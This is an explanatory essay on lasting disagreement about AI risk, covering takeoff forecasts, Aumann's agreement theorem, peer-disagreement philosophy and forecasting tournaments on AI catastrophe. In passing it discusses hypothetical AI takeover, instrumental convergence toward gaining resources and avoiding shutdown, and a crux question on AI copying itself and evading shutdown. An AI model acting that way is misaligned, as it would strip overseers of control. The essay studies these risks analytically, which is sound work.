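In both accounts, the main change was in how soon they expected very capable AI. They had mostly thought the problem was far off until ChatGPT and GPT-4 convinced them otherwise, and arguments that had been available for years then seemed much more urgent. Unlike Christiano, neither man had spent years working through MIRI's arguments and rejecting them. Events may have done little to settle the debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano because neither of them had based his position on AI being far away.

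These are also two men's own explanations of why they changed their minds, and people can be wrong about that. Even a striking event changes the minds of only those experts whose views made it surprising. LeCun saw the same systems and was not persuaded. He thinks language models are a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence, so their progress gives him much less reason to worry.

*I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* notes that Hinton had named reasoning as the area where people were still better than AI. It calls for sceptics to state their expectations before AI beats people at mathematics, and argues that many had no definite expectation and could accept any outcome without surprise. The reaction to the 2025 medals suggests that this concern was reasonable. One commenter on *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* wrote that the headline result "was obviously going to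 happen", and another replied that the prediction market had stood at about 40% beforehand.

### How the takeoff forecasts have fared

Neither kind of takeoff has happened by Christiano's test, because as of late 2026 world output has not doubled in four years, let alone in one. That does little to show which view is right, since both men expected ordinary growth in the early 2020s. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay at around 5% until the end, and Christiano gave only a 25% chance to four years of growth above 10% before 2045.

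Defenders of the fast view argue that if powerful AI is close, there is little time left for a slow takeoff. If output is going to double during 2030, a slow takeoff would require it to double first between the start of 2026 and the end of 2029. That means average growth of 19% a year, and growth in 2026 has been far below that. So anyone who expects AI to transform the world within the next few years is predicting what Christiano called a fast takeoff, even if they think they agree with him. Someone who expects the transformation in the 2040s can still believe in a slow takeoff.

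AI's abilities have improved more smoothly than some people on the fast side expected. One of them admits to being mildly surprised, but says the old debate was mainly about what happens once AI can do AI research and improve itself. That person would bet at 2:1 that the central predictions of Christiano's essay will prove wrong.

Both sides can find support in the work of METR, a non-profit that measures AI by how long the tasks it can complete would take a skilled person. In "Time Horizon 1.1", published in January 2026, METR found that the length of tasks AI could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. This is a large acceleration, but it came over a series of models rather than in one leap. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current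 tasks, so further progress will be harder to measure.

The Olympiad medals are ambiguous in the same way. Two of the richest AI developers won them with general language models, and Christiano had said important advances would come from such developers. But Noam Brown of OpenAI said a small team had achieved his company's result using a research idea few people believed in, and that the result surprised many OpenAI researchers. This seems closer to Yudkowsky's account of how progress happens. Christiano could reply that the best score had risen by only one problem in a year, from four to five.

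The two views differ most about the period when AI does most of the work of improving AI. Yudkowsky expects that by the time events show which view is right, it will be too late for anyone to act.

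## The view that lasting disagreement counts against the arguments

An outsider might take the length of these disputes as a reason to doubt the whole field. A reader of Soares's 2023 essay made this case on behalf of machine learning engineers. The reader wrote that, from a distance, engineers see a field that still disagrees about basic matters and will carry on however well anyone criticises one part of it, and whose theories have produced hardly any concrete predictions that differ from what people already expected. On this view, engineers have little reason to engage with the field's arguments for a high risk of catastrophe.

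The reader accepted that alignment research may be immature. Alignment researchers often call their field "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that they haven't yet agreed on what good work looks like. But the reader inferred that researchers will eventually throw away more than 80% of what they have written, and that this makes alignment research unattractive to study.

One commenter disputed the claim that no criticism could end the field, saying that MIRI would "throw a party and close up shop" if someone convincingly showed that AGI would have human-friendly values by default. Another doubted this, because several weaker AI systems might still kill everyone before a friendly AGI could stop them. This reply partly supports the original claim, although it can be reasonable to keep a conclusion when one of two independent arguments for it fails.

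Another reader worried about which arguments the field's members get to hear. In this reader's invented example, there are 50 pieces of evidence for catastrophe and 500 against, but a forum has found only 25 of the 50 and 5 of the 500. Its members see five times as much evidence for catastrophe as against it, even though there is ten times as much against it in total. The reader didn't show that anything like this had happened. The reader also thought that machine learning researchers' doubts were themselves evidence, "in an Aumann sense".

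### Why ideal reasoners cannot agree to disagree

The phrase refers to a theorem that Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree*. If two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. A prior is the probability someone gives an event before receiving any private information, and a posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. Something is common knowledge if both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

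The two people may have completely different information, and neither needs to know what the other has seen. To see why they must still agree, take the set of all situations that fit what is common knowledge between them, and call it P. The first person's information divides P into parts P₁, P₂ and so on, and in every part their estimate of the event A is the same number, q₁. So for each part,

p(A and Pⱼ) = q₁ × p(Pⱼ).

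Adding up the parts gives p(A and P) = q₁ × p(P), so q₁ is the probability of A within P as a whole. The same steps show that the second person's estimate, q₂, is also the probability of A within P. Since they share a prior, q₁ = q₂.

People can know each other's estimates and still differ if the estimates are not common knowledge. Aumann's example can be described using a four-sided die. Maria and Tom each estimate the probability that a roll was either 1 or 4. Maria learns only whether it was low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4), and Tom learns only whether it was 4. If the roll is 1, Maria knows it was 1 or 2, so her estimate is 1/2. Tom knows only that it wasn't 4, so his is 1/3.

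Each can work out the other's estimate. But Tom can't tell whether Maria knows his, because if the roll had been a 3, she would have thought a 4 was possible. Suppose he says "a third" aloud, which tells everyone that the roll wasn't a 4. Maria repeats "a half", and Tom now learns that the roll wasn't a 3, because after a 3 she would have said zero. He concludes that it was a 1 or a 2 and changes his estimate to 1/2.

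Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed in *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982) that such exchanges always end in agreement if the two people share a prior and each can have only finitely many kinds of information. They only need to take turns announcing their estimates and revising them. They may repeat the same conflicting estimates for any number of rounds before one of them suddenly gives way. In rare cases, they may settle on a different estimate from the one they would have reached by pooling their evidence.

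### Whether the debaters ran out of time

The computer scientist Aaronson showed in *The Complexity of Agreement* that honest, rational people with a common prior can come close to agreement without taking absurdly long. He had initially guessed that the time required might explain why such people still disagree. To come within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ, two people need to exchange on the order of 1/(δε²) messages, however much they know. That is 1/(0.1 × 0.1²), or about a thousand messages, to come within 10 percentage points with 90% probability, and about a million to come within one point with 99% probability.

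The MIRI conversations ran to nearly 200,000 words, so they were not obviously too short. They are only loosely comparable to Aaronson's result, though, because the participants mostly exchanged arguments and seldom gave numbers. His result also describes what usually happens. *The Communication Cost of Agreement* notes that some pairs can need far longer, and that exact agreement may require each person to communicate everything they know.

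The calculations are a bigger obstacle than the talking. Aaronson designed a procedure for people with limited computing power, but its running time grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶). That expression is already a billion for the easier of the two targets above, and he acknowledged that the procedure was not practical. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* recovers his convergence result under much weaker assumptions, so people may not need to be perfect reasoners to benefit from exchanging estimates.

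A transcript alone cannot prove that the speakers were irrational. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) proves that almost any finite series of estimates could be the start of a rational conversation. For example, two people could each say 25% twice and then both jump to 75%. The one exception is that if someone claims complete certainty, the other must agree at once. But the proof works by inventing private information to fit the transcript, so it shows only that a rational explanation is possible.

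A more telling test is whether each speaker can predict how the other's next estimate will differ from their own. In Aaronson's example, Bob says there is a 5% chance that useful quantum computers will exist by 2050, and Alice replies that she thinks it is 90%. Most people in Alice's place would expect Bob to move to perhaps 10% or 15%. But if they are ideal reasoners with a common prior, she should expect his next estimate to be 90% on average. If she expected it to be lower, she would be expecting him to have good reasons for that, and should already have lowered her own.

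The alignment researchers fail this test badly. Soares was confident that after another hour of talking, Christiano would still be far from Soares's view, and Shah had listed most of Yudkowsky's reasons three months before Yudkowsky gave them. So at least one of the theorem's assumptions doesn't hold for them.

### Different starting points

The theorem still holds without several of its assumptions. *Are Disagreements Honest?* (Cowen and Hanson, 2004) lists results for people who are not quite sure they have understood each other, who make mistakes in logic, or who have many biases but also a "rational core" that tries to correct for them. For instance, a small chance of misunderstanding can justify only a small difference in estimates. But the theorem requires a common prior.

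Suppose an engineer starts with odds of 1:99 that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe, and an alignment researcher starts with odds of 9:1. Both then see the same experiment and agree that its result is four times as probable if the danger is real. The engineer's odds become 4:99 and the researcher's 36:1. Both have correctly moved in the same direction, but the gap between their probabilities has grown. The table shows what happens as they see more independent results of the same strength.

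| Shared results, each with a Bayes factor of 4 | Engineer | Researcher | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% | 89 |
| 1 | 4% | 97% | 93 |
| 2 | 14% | 99% | 85 |
| 4 | 72% | more than 99.9% | 28 |
| 6 | 98% | more than 99.9% | 2 |

Six such results would bring their views together, but one would not, and the Olympiad bet had a Bayes factor of only 2. The figures in the table also apply only if they agree on how strong each result is. Yudkowsky and Shah didn't agree on how much human evolution shows about AI training. If people also disagree about how strong the evidence is, even unlimited shared evidence may not bring their views together.

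Different priors don't fully explain why Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree, because something must have caused the difference. Aaronson suggests friends, careers or kindergarten teachers as possible causes. Before the first such influence, the two people had the same prior, so what look like different priors are the results of different experiences. Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon priors require origin disputes*, argues that you can't expect beliefs based on your prior to be more accurate than other people's unless you have reason to think that whatever produced your prior was better at tracking the truth.

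Cowen and Hanson suspect that most lasting disagreements come from people's prior belief that they reason better than others. They cite a survey in which 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. They call a disagreement "dishonest" if it comes mainly from people breaking standards of reasoning that they apply to others. By this definition, people can be dishonest while sincerely believing everything they say.

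In Cowen and Hanson's example, John believes that he reasons better than Mary, but accepts that if he had been Mary, he would have believed the reverse. Soares's belief that Christiano is the one making a mistake looks similar. But Soares had worked on the question for years and may have had good reasons to trust his own judgement. Cowen and Hanson criticise people who favour themselves without much evidence, and nobody has shown that Soares did this.

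Knowing about the theorem doesn't seem to reduce disagreement much. Cowen and Hanson report that academics who accept its conclusion still disagree, including with each other. They thank Yudkowsky for comments on the paper, and four years later he and Hanson began a debate that remains unresolved. In *On Disagreement, Again*, Hanson has since moved to what he calls a "mixed intermediate position" on disagreement.

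Aumann was cautious about applying his result to real people. He noted that people who respect each other often disagree strongly about probabilities, which might be evidence against their sharing a prior. But they might also suspect each other of making systematic errors or ignoring information they find unpleasant. The second explanation fits Soares and Christiano well.

### Disagreement between equals

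Philosophers have asked what people should do if they can't explain a disagreement in any of these ways. They call two people epistemic peers on a question if neither is better placed to answer it. Kelly (2006), in *The epistemic significance of disagreement*, uses the term for people who have seen the same evidence and arguments and are equals in qualities such as intelligence, honesty and thoroughness.

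Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, argues that you should give a peer's conclusion the same weight as your own. He imagines two equally good judges at a horse race, one confident that horse A won and the other that horse B did. Suppose each could reasonably be 70% confident of being right, just because the opinion was their own. After many such disagreements, each could conclude that they were the better judge without learning the result of any race. Elga finds this absurd, so he thinks each should be 50% confident.

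Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, gives a more familiar case. Two friends often work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads, and when they have disagreed, each has been right equally often. One evening, one gets $43 and the other gets $45. Neither is tired or drunk, and neither feels more confident than usual. Christensen thinks each should now consider the two answers about equally likely.

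He also discusses a case much closer to alignment. Two doctors examine the same patient, and only two theories could explain the symptoms. One doctor gives 65% to theory A because it is simpler, while the other gives 65% to theory B because it fits the data slightly better. Christensen thinks the first doctor should either conclude that the colleague is weighing the evidence wrongly or move towards the colleague's view. Saying that both opinions are reasonable may seem open-minded, but if the treatment for A is excruciating, the first doctor can hardly prescribe it while admitting that the evidence supports the other opinion just as well.

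Ngo and Yudkowsky gave different weights to abstract principles and successful predictions, and each mostly chose the first of these options. Christensen's argument is compatible with this, but it implies that they couldn't treat the difference as a matter of taste, because the stakes were too high.

Kelly rejects the idea that disagreement with a peer is in itself a good reason for doubt. He thinks people should respond to the original evidence. If you have correctly judged that it supports your conclusion, you may keep your view, and the peer who misjudged it should change theirs. Kelly admits he finds it unsettling that many philosophers reject this position, but he thinks he wouldn't if he were more rational. In the later *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence* (2010), Kelly still opposes always splitting the difference, but he gives peers' opinions some weight and accepts that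 enough independent peers can outweigh one's own assessment of the evidence.

These views have very different implications for Christiano and Yudkowsky. In 2023, Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. Suppose, for illustration, that Yudkowsky put it at 95%. If they gave each other equal weight by averaging the two numbers, they would both end up at about 59%. Taking the geometric mean of their odds instead would give about 70%. (Elga doesn't think that giving equal weight generally means averaging probabilities, and Cowen and Hanson point out that people can disagree about where the middle is.) On Kelly's earlier view, whichever of them had judged the evidence correctly should keep his estimate, and the other should adopt it.

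Kelly's advice is hard to use in practice. Yudkowsky and Christiano each think they have judged the evidence correctly, so both can try to follow the advice without changing their minds. Kelly could correctly reply that one of them is then failing to follow it, but neither man can tell which one from his own confidence.

Elga argues that people in long, tangled disputes rarely count each other as peers, so his view doesn't require a large shift from both sides. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion. They have also discussed souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants, and Ann thinks Beth was wrong about most of these too. So even if Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she has other grounds for expecting Beth to get it wrong. She may still consider Beth clever, honest and well informed.

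The alignment dispute has the same structure. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about takeover, and also about what chimpanzees show, whether GPT-3 was close to AGI, and whether natural selection or animal breeding is the better analogy for training. Soares praises Christiano's ability, not his likelihood of being right on these questions. By Elga's reasoning, Yudkowsky could give Christiano's estimate very little weight, and might even become more confident on hearing it.

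This makes the equal weight view easier to accept but less useful here. Each side discounts the other because of earlier disagreements that nobody has settled either. The friends in the restaurant could rely on a record of bills they had later checked. Christiano and Yudkowsky had almost no such record, and their one agreed bet was on a question neither knew well, so neither can show an outsider that he is the better judge.

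### Whether insiders can set dissent aside

One commenter on Soares's essay argued that if you have examined your opponents' arguments and found them unconvincing, you don't also need to count their disagreement as evidence, because it is, "if not explained away, then at least screened off". The commenter used the same reasoning against comparisons with earlier technologies, arguing that someone who has studied how AGI differs from them learns nothing more from how often past predictions of disaster failed.

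Screening off is a real feature of probability. If a colleague expects rain only because of a forecast that you have also read, the colleague's opinion gives you no further reason to expect rain. This holds only if you have seen everything relevant that your colleague has seen and have no reason to doubt your own reading of it.

The restaurant case doesn't meet the second condition. Both friends can see the whole bill and know how to divide it, but the friend who got $43 still has reason to suspect an arithmetic mistake when the other gets $45. A calculator would remove most of that doubt. Alignment researchers have no such tool for the steps they disagree about, which are judgements of plausibility.

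As an invented example, suppose half of all arguments of a certain kind are sound, and Maria judges them correctly 80% of the time. When she judges one sound, she should be 80% confident that it is. If Tom is equally reliable and independently judges it unsound, her confidence should fall to 50%. But if Maria has checked so thoroughly that she is right 99% of the time, and Tom is still right 80% of the time, his dissent should lower her confidence only from 99% to about 96%. So the commenter is right that careful examination can make dissent matter much less. But it is hard to know whether one's own examination was thorough enough to be right 99% of the time or only 80%.

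The commenter conceded that people's estimates narrow as they follow any line of thought, right or wrong. That explains why insiders are more confident than outsiders, but it gives outsiders no reason to share that confidence.

The first condition fails too, at least by Yudkowsky's own account. He thinks much of what he knows comes from practice and is hard to put into words. If that is true of him, it may also be true of Christiano, who has practical experience too. Neither man can then be sure he has examined all of the other's reasons, so each should still treat the other's disagreement as some evidence against his own view.

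The number of people on each side also matters, but only if they have thought independently. Elga accepts that the judgement of 99 independent peers should outweigh one person's, as it would on a question in arithmetic. The overlap between Christiano's list and the commenter's private one is a little evidence that the two thought independently, though they belonged to the same small field and had read much of the same work. Soares's agreement with Yudkowsky adds less support than a stranger's would, because they had worked together for years.

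### What an outsider can infer

By Aumann's agreement theorem, two people who share a prior, reason correctly and make their estimates common knowledge will agree. Since the alignment researchers still disagreed, at least one of them made a mistake, or their priors differed, or they had not finished sharing what they knew. The theorem treats both sides alike, so their disagreement can't show which side was wrong. If the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Christiano counts against one man's arguments, it also counts against the other's.

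How much a long dispute should lower an outsider's confidence in a worrying argument depends on how easily people can test it. Suppose that in a field with decisive experiments, experts still dispute 20% of sound claims after ten years, and 90% of unsound ones. The Bayes factor is 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, so someone who started at 50% confidence in a disputed claim should drop to 18%. In a field without such experiments, the figures might be 90% and 95%, and the same person would drop only to 49%.

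Alignment in 2021 was much more like the second field. Its central claims concern AI systems that nobody has built, and one commenter on Soares's essay added that researchers can't learn about extinction by trial and error. So the lack of distinctive predictions, which the engineer complained about, is a better reason for caution than the disagreement. That complaint applies to Christiano as well as to Yudkowsky, although Christiano offered more forecasts.

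Caution also gives an engineer little reason to ignore the risk. Suppose the engineer gives 90% weight to an expert who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, and 10% weight to one who puts it at 95%. The combined estimate is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 95% = 18.5%. To get well below 10%, the engineer would have to find better judges who give much lower estimates, as many generalist forecasters do, or examine the arguments and find them weak. The reader who raised the complaint acknowledged that if the case for a high risk doesn't depend on the field's unsettled theories, engineers have a reason to care about alignment even in its present state.

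## Two organised attempts to bring forecasters together on AI risk

Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict events, have recorded debaters' probabilities both before and after they talked, which nobody had done in the earlier MIRI debates. In both of their studies, people who worry about AI exchanged arguments for months with superforecasters, most of whom worry much less.

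### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts on possible threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear weapons and biological risks. The rest were superforecasters, whose record of accuracy comes from questions that resolve within about two years. Participants worked in teams through several stages, forecasting the chance of various disasters by 2100, answering dozens of shorter-range questions, and explaining their reasons to one another.

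The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so they offered bonuses to people who wrote persuasive reasons and predicted other participants' forecasts well. They wanted to find out whether skill at predicting other people's forecasts is an early sign of reliable long-range forecasting.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, and that experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, compared with 0.38% for the median superforecaster. For AI catastrophes, which include lesser disasters, the medians were 12% and 2.13%.

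Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that this disagreement would be puzzling if the participants had been ideal Bayesian reasoners. They think participants were more likely looking for evidence that confirmed their existing views, because events were unlikely to prove them wrong any time soon. They support this with the finding that strong believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts only about the distant future and overestimated how worried other participants were.

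Both findings fit this explanation, but neither shows that the worried participants were wrong. Someone who thinks the danger begins only when AI is far more capable should make fairly ordinary forecasts for the next few years, as Yudkowsky and Christiano both did for economic growth. Someone whose colleagues mostly worry about AI may overestimate how many other people worry about it.

Some participants partly blamed the format. One had often changed their mind in conversation but doubted they had ever done so in a slow comment thread, and had wanted to set up a Discord server and calls. Another usually waited more than a week for feedback, and by then had forgotten the reasoning behind the forecast. A third thought that strong team identities had made people stubborn, and also partly blamed dropouts. Among the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The MIRI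 debaters talked live on Discord and still didn't converge, but their talks differed from the tournament in too many other ways to show that the tournament's format didn't hinder agreement.

### The 2023 collaboration

Some readers of the tournament's results offered another explanation, that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before. Rosenberg and Karger's team tested this explanation in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a joint study by people who disagree, designed to find what would change their minds.

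The organisers recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people who were concerned about AI. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts, all of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI, and the organisers expected each of them to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%.

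The project lasted eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant spent 31. The organisers asked the sceptics to read a series of essays by Karnofsky on why this century might be the most important in history, and most of the sceptics attended three sessions where they could question experts on AI risk. The two groups argued on a private forum, and each participant had a video call with someone from the other group every two weeks. The organisers moderated about 35 of these calls, each an hour long. With two people on each call and 22 participants, that averages a little over three hours per participant, so participants spent most of their time reading, writing and forecasting.

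All of them forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition was narrower than Ord's and covered human extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years with fewer than a million people or world output below $1 trillion a year. An AI takeover that left a large population and economy in place wouldn't count.

The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The gap shrank by about a fifth, from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points. But a gap measured in percentage points barely reflects large relative changes in very small probabilities. If a sceptic moved from 0.1% to 1%, the gap would hardly change, even though the sceptic would think catastrophe ten times as likely as before.

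Log-odds avoid this problem. To get them, divide the probability that something happens by the probability that it doesn't, then take the logarithm:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p)).

A probability of 25% means odds of 1:3 and log-odds of −1.10. A probability of 0.1% means odds of 1:999 and log-odds of −6.91, so the groups started 5.81 apart in log-odds. On this scale, going from 0.1% to 1% is as large a change as going from 25% to 77%. Evidence with a given Bayes factor shifts everyone's log-odds by the same amount, whatever their starting point.

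| How the gap is measured | Start | End | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medians, percentage points | 24.9 | 19.9 | 20% |
| Medians, log-odds | 5.81 | 5.34 | 8% |
| Means, percentage points | 27.9 | 23.3 | 16% |
| Means, log-odds | 4.29 | 4.21 | 2% |

In log-odds, the gap between the medians shrank by only about 8%, and the gap between the means hardly changed. The sceptics' mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, although their median rose.

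Even this small movement was only partly due to persuasion. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six said that, in the months after GPT-4 came out, governments and the public were taking AI more seriously than they had expected. One of these three went from 60% to 30%. A fourth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived. A fifth had come to think that an AI takeover was more likely to leave people alive, which lowers the forecast but doesn't make the future much better. The sixth gave no reason. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error.

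Small or unclear shifts may be normal when experts work with their opponents. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in these collaborations whether they or their adversary had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated.

The researchers tested four possible explanations for the lasting disagreement on AI: the two groups didn't understand each other, expected different things by 2030, expected different things in the longer run, or disagreed about much more than AI.

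### Whether the groups understood each other

At the end of the project, the researchers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, then compared each group's arguments for its own view with its opponents' version of them. The lists matched well. The sceptics argued that extinction by 2100 would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is very hard, and that theoretical arguments shouldn't count for much without real examples. The concerned group gave all three when summarising the sceptics' case.

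The sceptics could likewise explain that AI was improving quickly, that alignment was technically hard, and that competition might make companies careless. They also understood the argument from instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown.

A reader commenting on a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute pointed out that the sceptics had left out the concerned group's first argument when they described its case. That argument was that humanity will survive only if many things go right, some of which seem unlikely. The sceptics used similar reasoning when they argued that extinction requires many things to go wrong, and they may not have noticed that it could also be used against them.

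Seven of the 11 sceptics and six of the 11 concerned participants were satisfied with the other group, though some people still felt misunderstood. Participants could state each other's main points and still remained far apart. But nobody had to pass an ideological Turing test judged by the other side, so participants may have known the arguments without seeing why anyone found them convincing. Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against misunderstanding "moderate", which seems right.

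### What each group said would move it

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of which people could check by 2030. They turned the 33 most promising into forecasting questions that each took about ten minutes, and chose four for about an hour's work. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely they would consider existential catastrophe if the event happened.

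The table shows median answers for five of these questions. For comparison, the groups began the project at 0.1% and 25%.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance of the event | Sceptics: risk if it happens | Concerned: chance of the event | Concerned: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
| The median superforecaster gives AI extinction at least 5% | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |
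| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 3% | 0.1% | 20% | 6% |
| Experts agree on a solution to alignment that should work in principle | 5% | 0.1% | 5% | 2% |
| Major powers declare war on each other and fight for at least a year | 2% | 0.2% | 11.5% | 40% |

The best question for bringing the groups together was the first, on whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar organisation would find these abilities in a leading AI system by the end of 2030. It was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant, counting a slightly different version of the question.

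The researchers illustrated its effect with a typical pair, whom they called Blake and Yael. Blake began at 0.2% and Yael at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If evaluators find the abilities, Blake would rise to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, and the gap would grow to about 30 points. If they don't, Yael would drop to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to about 19. The researchers combined the pair's forecasts into a 22% chance that evaluators will find the abilities, which means the gap would shrink on average by about one point, or 5%.

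The question would bring this pair closer mainly if evaluators didn't find the abilities and Yael became less worried as a result. The median sceptic would become ten times as worried if evaluators did find them, but sees only a 1% chance of that.

The sceptics' low estimates also limit how much they can expect to move. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later reaching 1% or higher, because 10% × 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. The researchers point out that if a single likely event would close most of the gap, the two groups would already disagree less. The 5% figure doesn't limit how much people will learn by 2030, because several events could happen together and nobody asked participants how they would respond to combinations.

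The sceptics wanted demonstrations because they distrusted long arguments about things nobody had observed. One objected to "risk assessments based on thought experiments not evidence". They also had specific doubts that a demonstration could address. Many questioned whether AI would seek power by default or could kill everyone quickly, and many expected society to respond well to early warnings. They would become much more worried if AI caused two separate disasters with rising death tolls, or deliberately swung a democratic election.

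A laboratory demonstration might not be enough to change people's minds. Another question was about at least four peer-reviewed examples of AI models showing instrumental convergence in different domains. This made no difference to the median person in either group. One concerned participant thought such examples would be easy to produce, and one sceptic thought they would only make people less willing to trust AI to act on its own. The sceptics wanted evidence that AI was dangerous in the real world.

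An agreed theoretical solution to alignment would cut the concerned group's median risk estimate from 25% to 2%, but it wouldn't change the median sceptic's. The sceptics would still see a solution on paper as only a theoretical argument, even though it would be good news.

Four of the five alignment researchers in the table (Christiano, Soares, Ngo and Shah, but not Neel Nanda) had taken part in the MIRI dialogues. Their opinions mattered a great deal to the concerned group, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered this question wouldn't change their forecasts at all. One of them said that these researchers "seem to think very differently to me". The sceptics would pay more attention if superforecasters became worried.

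Each group might have good reasons to trust its own experts, who would presumably change their minds only after learning something important. But relying on them makes agreement between the groups harder. Even if the MIRI debaters had all ended up agreeing, most of these sceptics would have had little interest in the result.

### Longer horizons

The groups disagreed much less about whether powerful AI would arrive. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They differed over what would follow. The concerned group's median estimate for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045. The sceptics' median was 2450, and three of them said it would never happen.

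Sceptics expected the delay partly because AI might need physical abilities that develop more slowly than its cognitive ones, and because some important tasks might still require people. The median sceptic also gave a 20.4% chance that people would build powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

One participant suggested asking about a wider range of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and a severe fall in human well-being.

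| When AI first causes one of these outcomes | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

(The columns don't add up to exactly 100% because each figure is a separate median.)

The totals are surprisingly close, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group, which means much of the disagreement is about timing. But the two groups may have been thinking of different outcomes. The sceptics thought it more likely than the concerned group did that human misuse of AI would make people miserable by 2100 (4% against 2%), and much less likely that AI would deliberately cause extinction by then (0.02% against 12%). The median sceptic gave a 1% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of people within a five-year period before 2100, while the median concerned participant gave 32%, so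 their disagreement went beyond whether a few people would survive in remote places.

The participants also forecast the probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070. The median forecast was 43% in the concerned group and 2% among the sceptics, and every sceptic gave a lower figure than every concerned participant. But views on how such growth would affect the risk of catastrophe didn't divide by group. Ten participants thought it would raise the risk, eight thought it would lower it, and four thought it would make no difference. Some saw rapid growth as a sign that AI was becoming dangerously powerful, and others saw it as evidence that people had learned to control it. An economic test of takeoff like Christiano's might therefore settle how fast AI changes the economy without settling how worried people should be.

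### Disagreements that go beyond AI

The researchers thought the two groups differed most deeply in how they approached the future. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one, such as humans, arrives. The sceptics were also less willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps. Ngo had raised a similar objection to Yudkowsky's use of abstract principles, but these sceptics, most of whom came from outside the field, went further.

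One reader objected that nobody had checked whether the concerned participants reasoned this way about other subjects. If they trusted long arguments only about AI risk, they might be making an exception for an idea they were attached to. Another reader suggested that the difference came from the positions themselves, because a sceptic can point out that AI has never wiped anyone out, while anyone who predicts a break with the past must explain why it will happen.

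The first reader accepted this but thought it weakened the concerned group's case, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong. The reader wrote that if an argument fails to persuade smart people with a good record of prediction, that strongly suggests it isn't good enough. The reader also thought AI safety researchers had more reason to be biased, since they would be among the most important people in history if they were right.

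This is a serious argument for giving the superforecasters' opinion some weight. How much it deserves depends partly on whether their accuracy on short-range questions extends to questions about AI.

### How accurate the forecasters have been

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with what happened. Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more.

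| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

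The experts' figure for the Olympiad was close to the 8% Christiano gave in his bet with Yudkowsky. The median expert had expected AI to win gold in 2030, and the median superforecaster in 2035.

The experts therefore did better on AI. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts by a combined Bayes factor of about 65. But they were far from independent, because all four depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, and anyone who didn't foresee it would have got most of them wrong.

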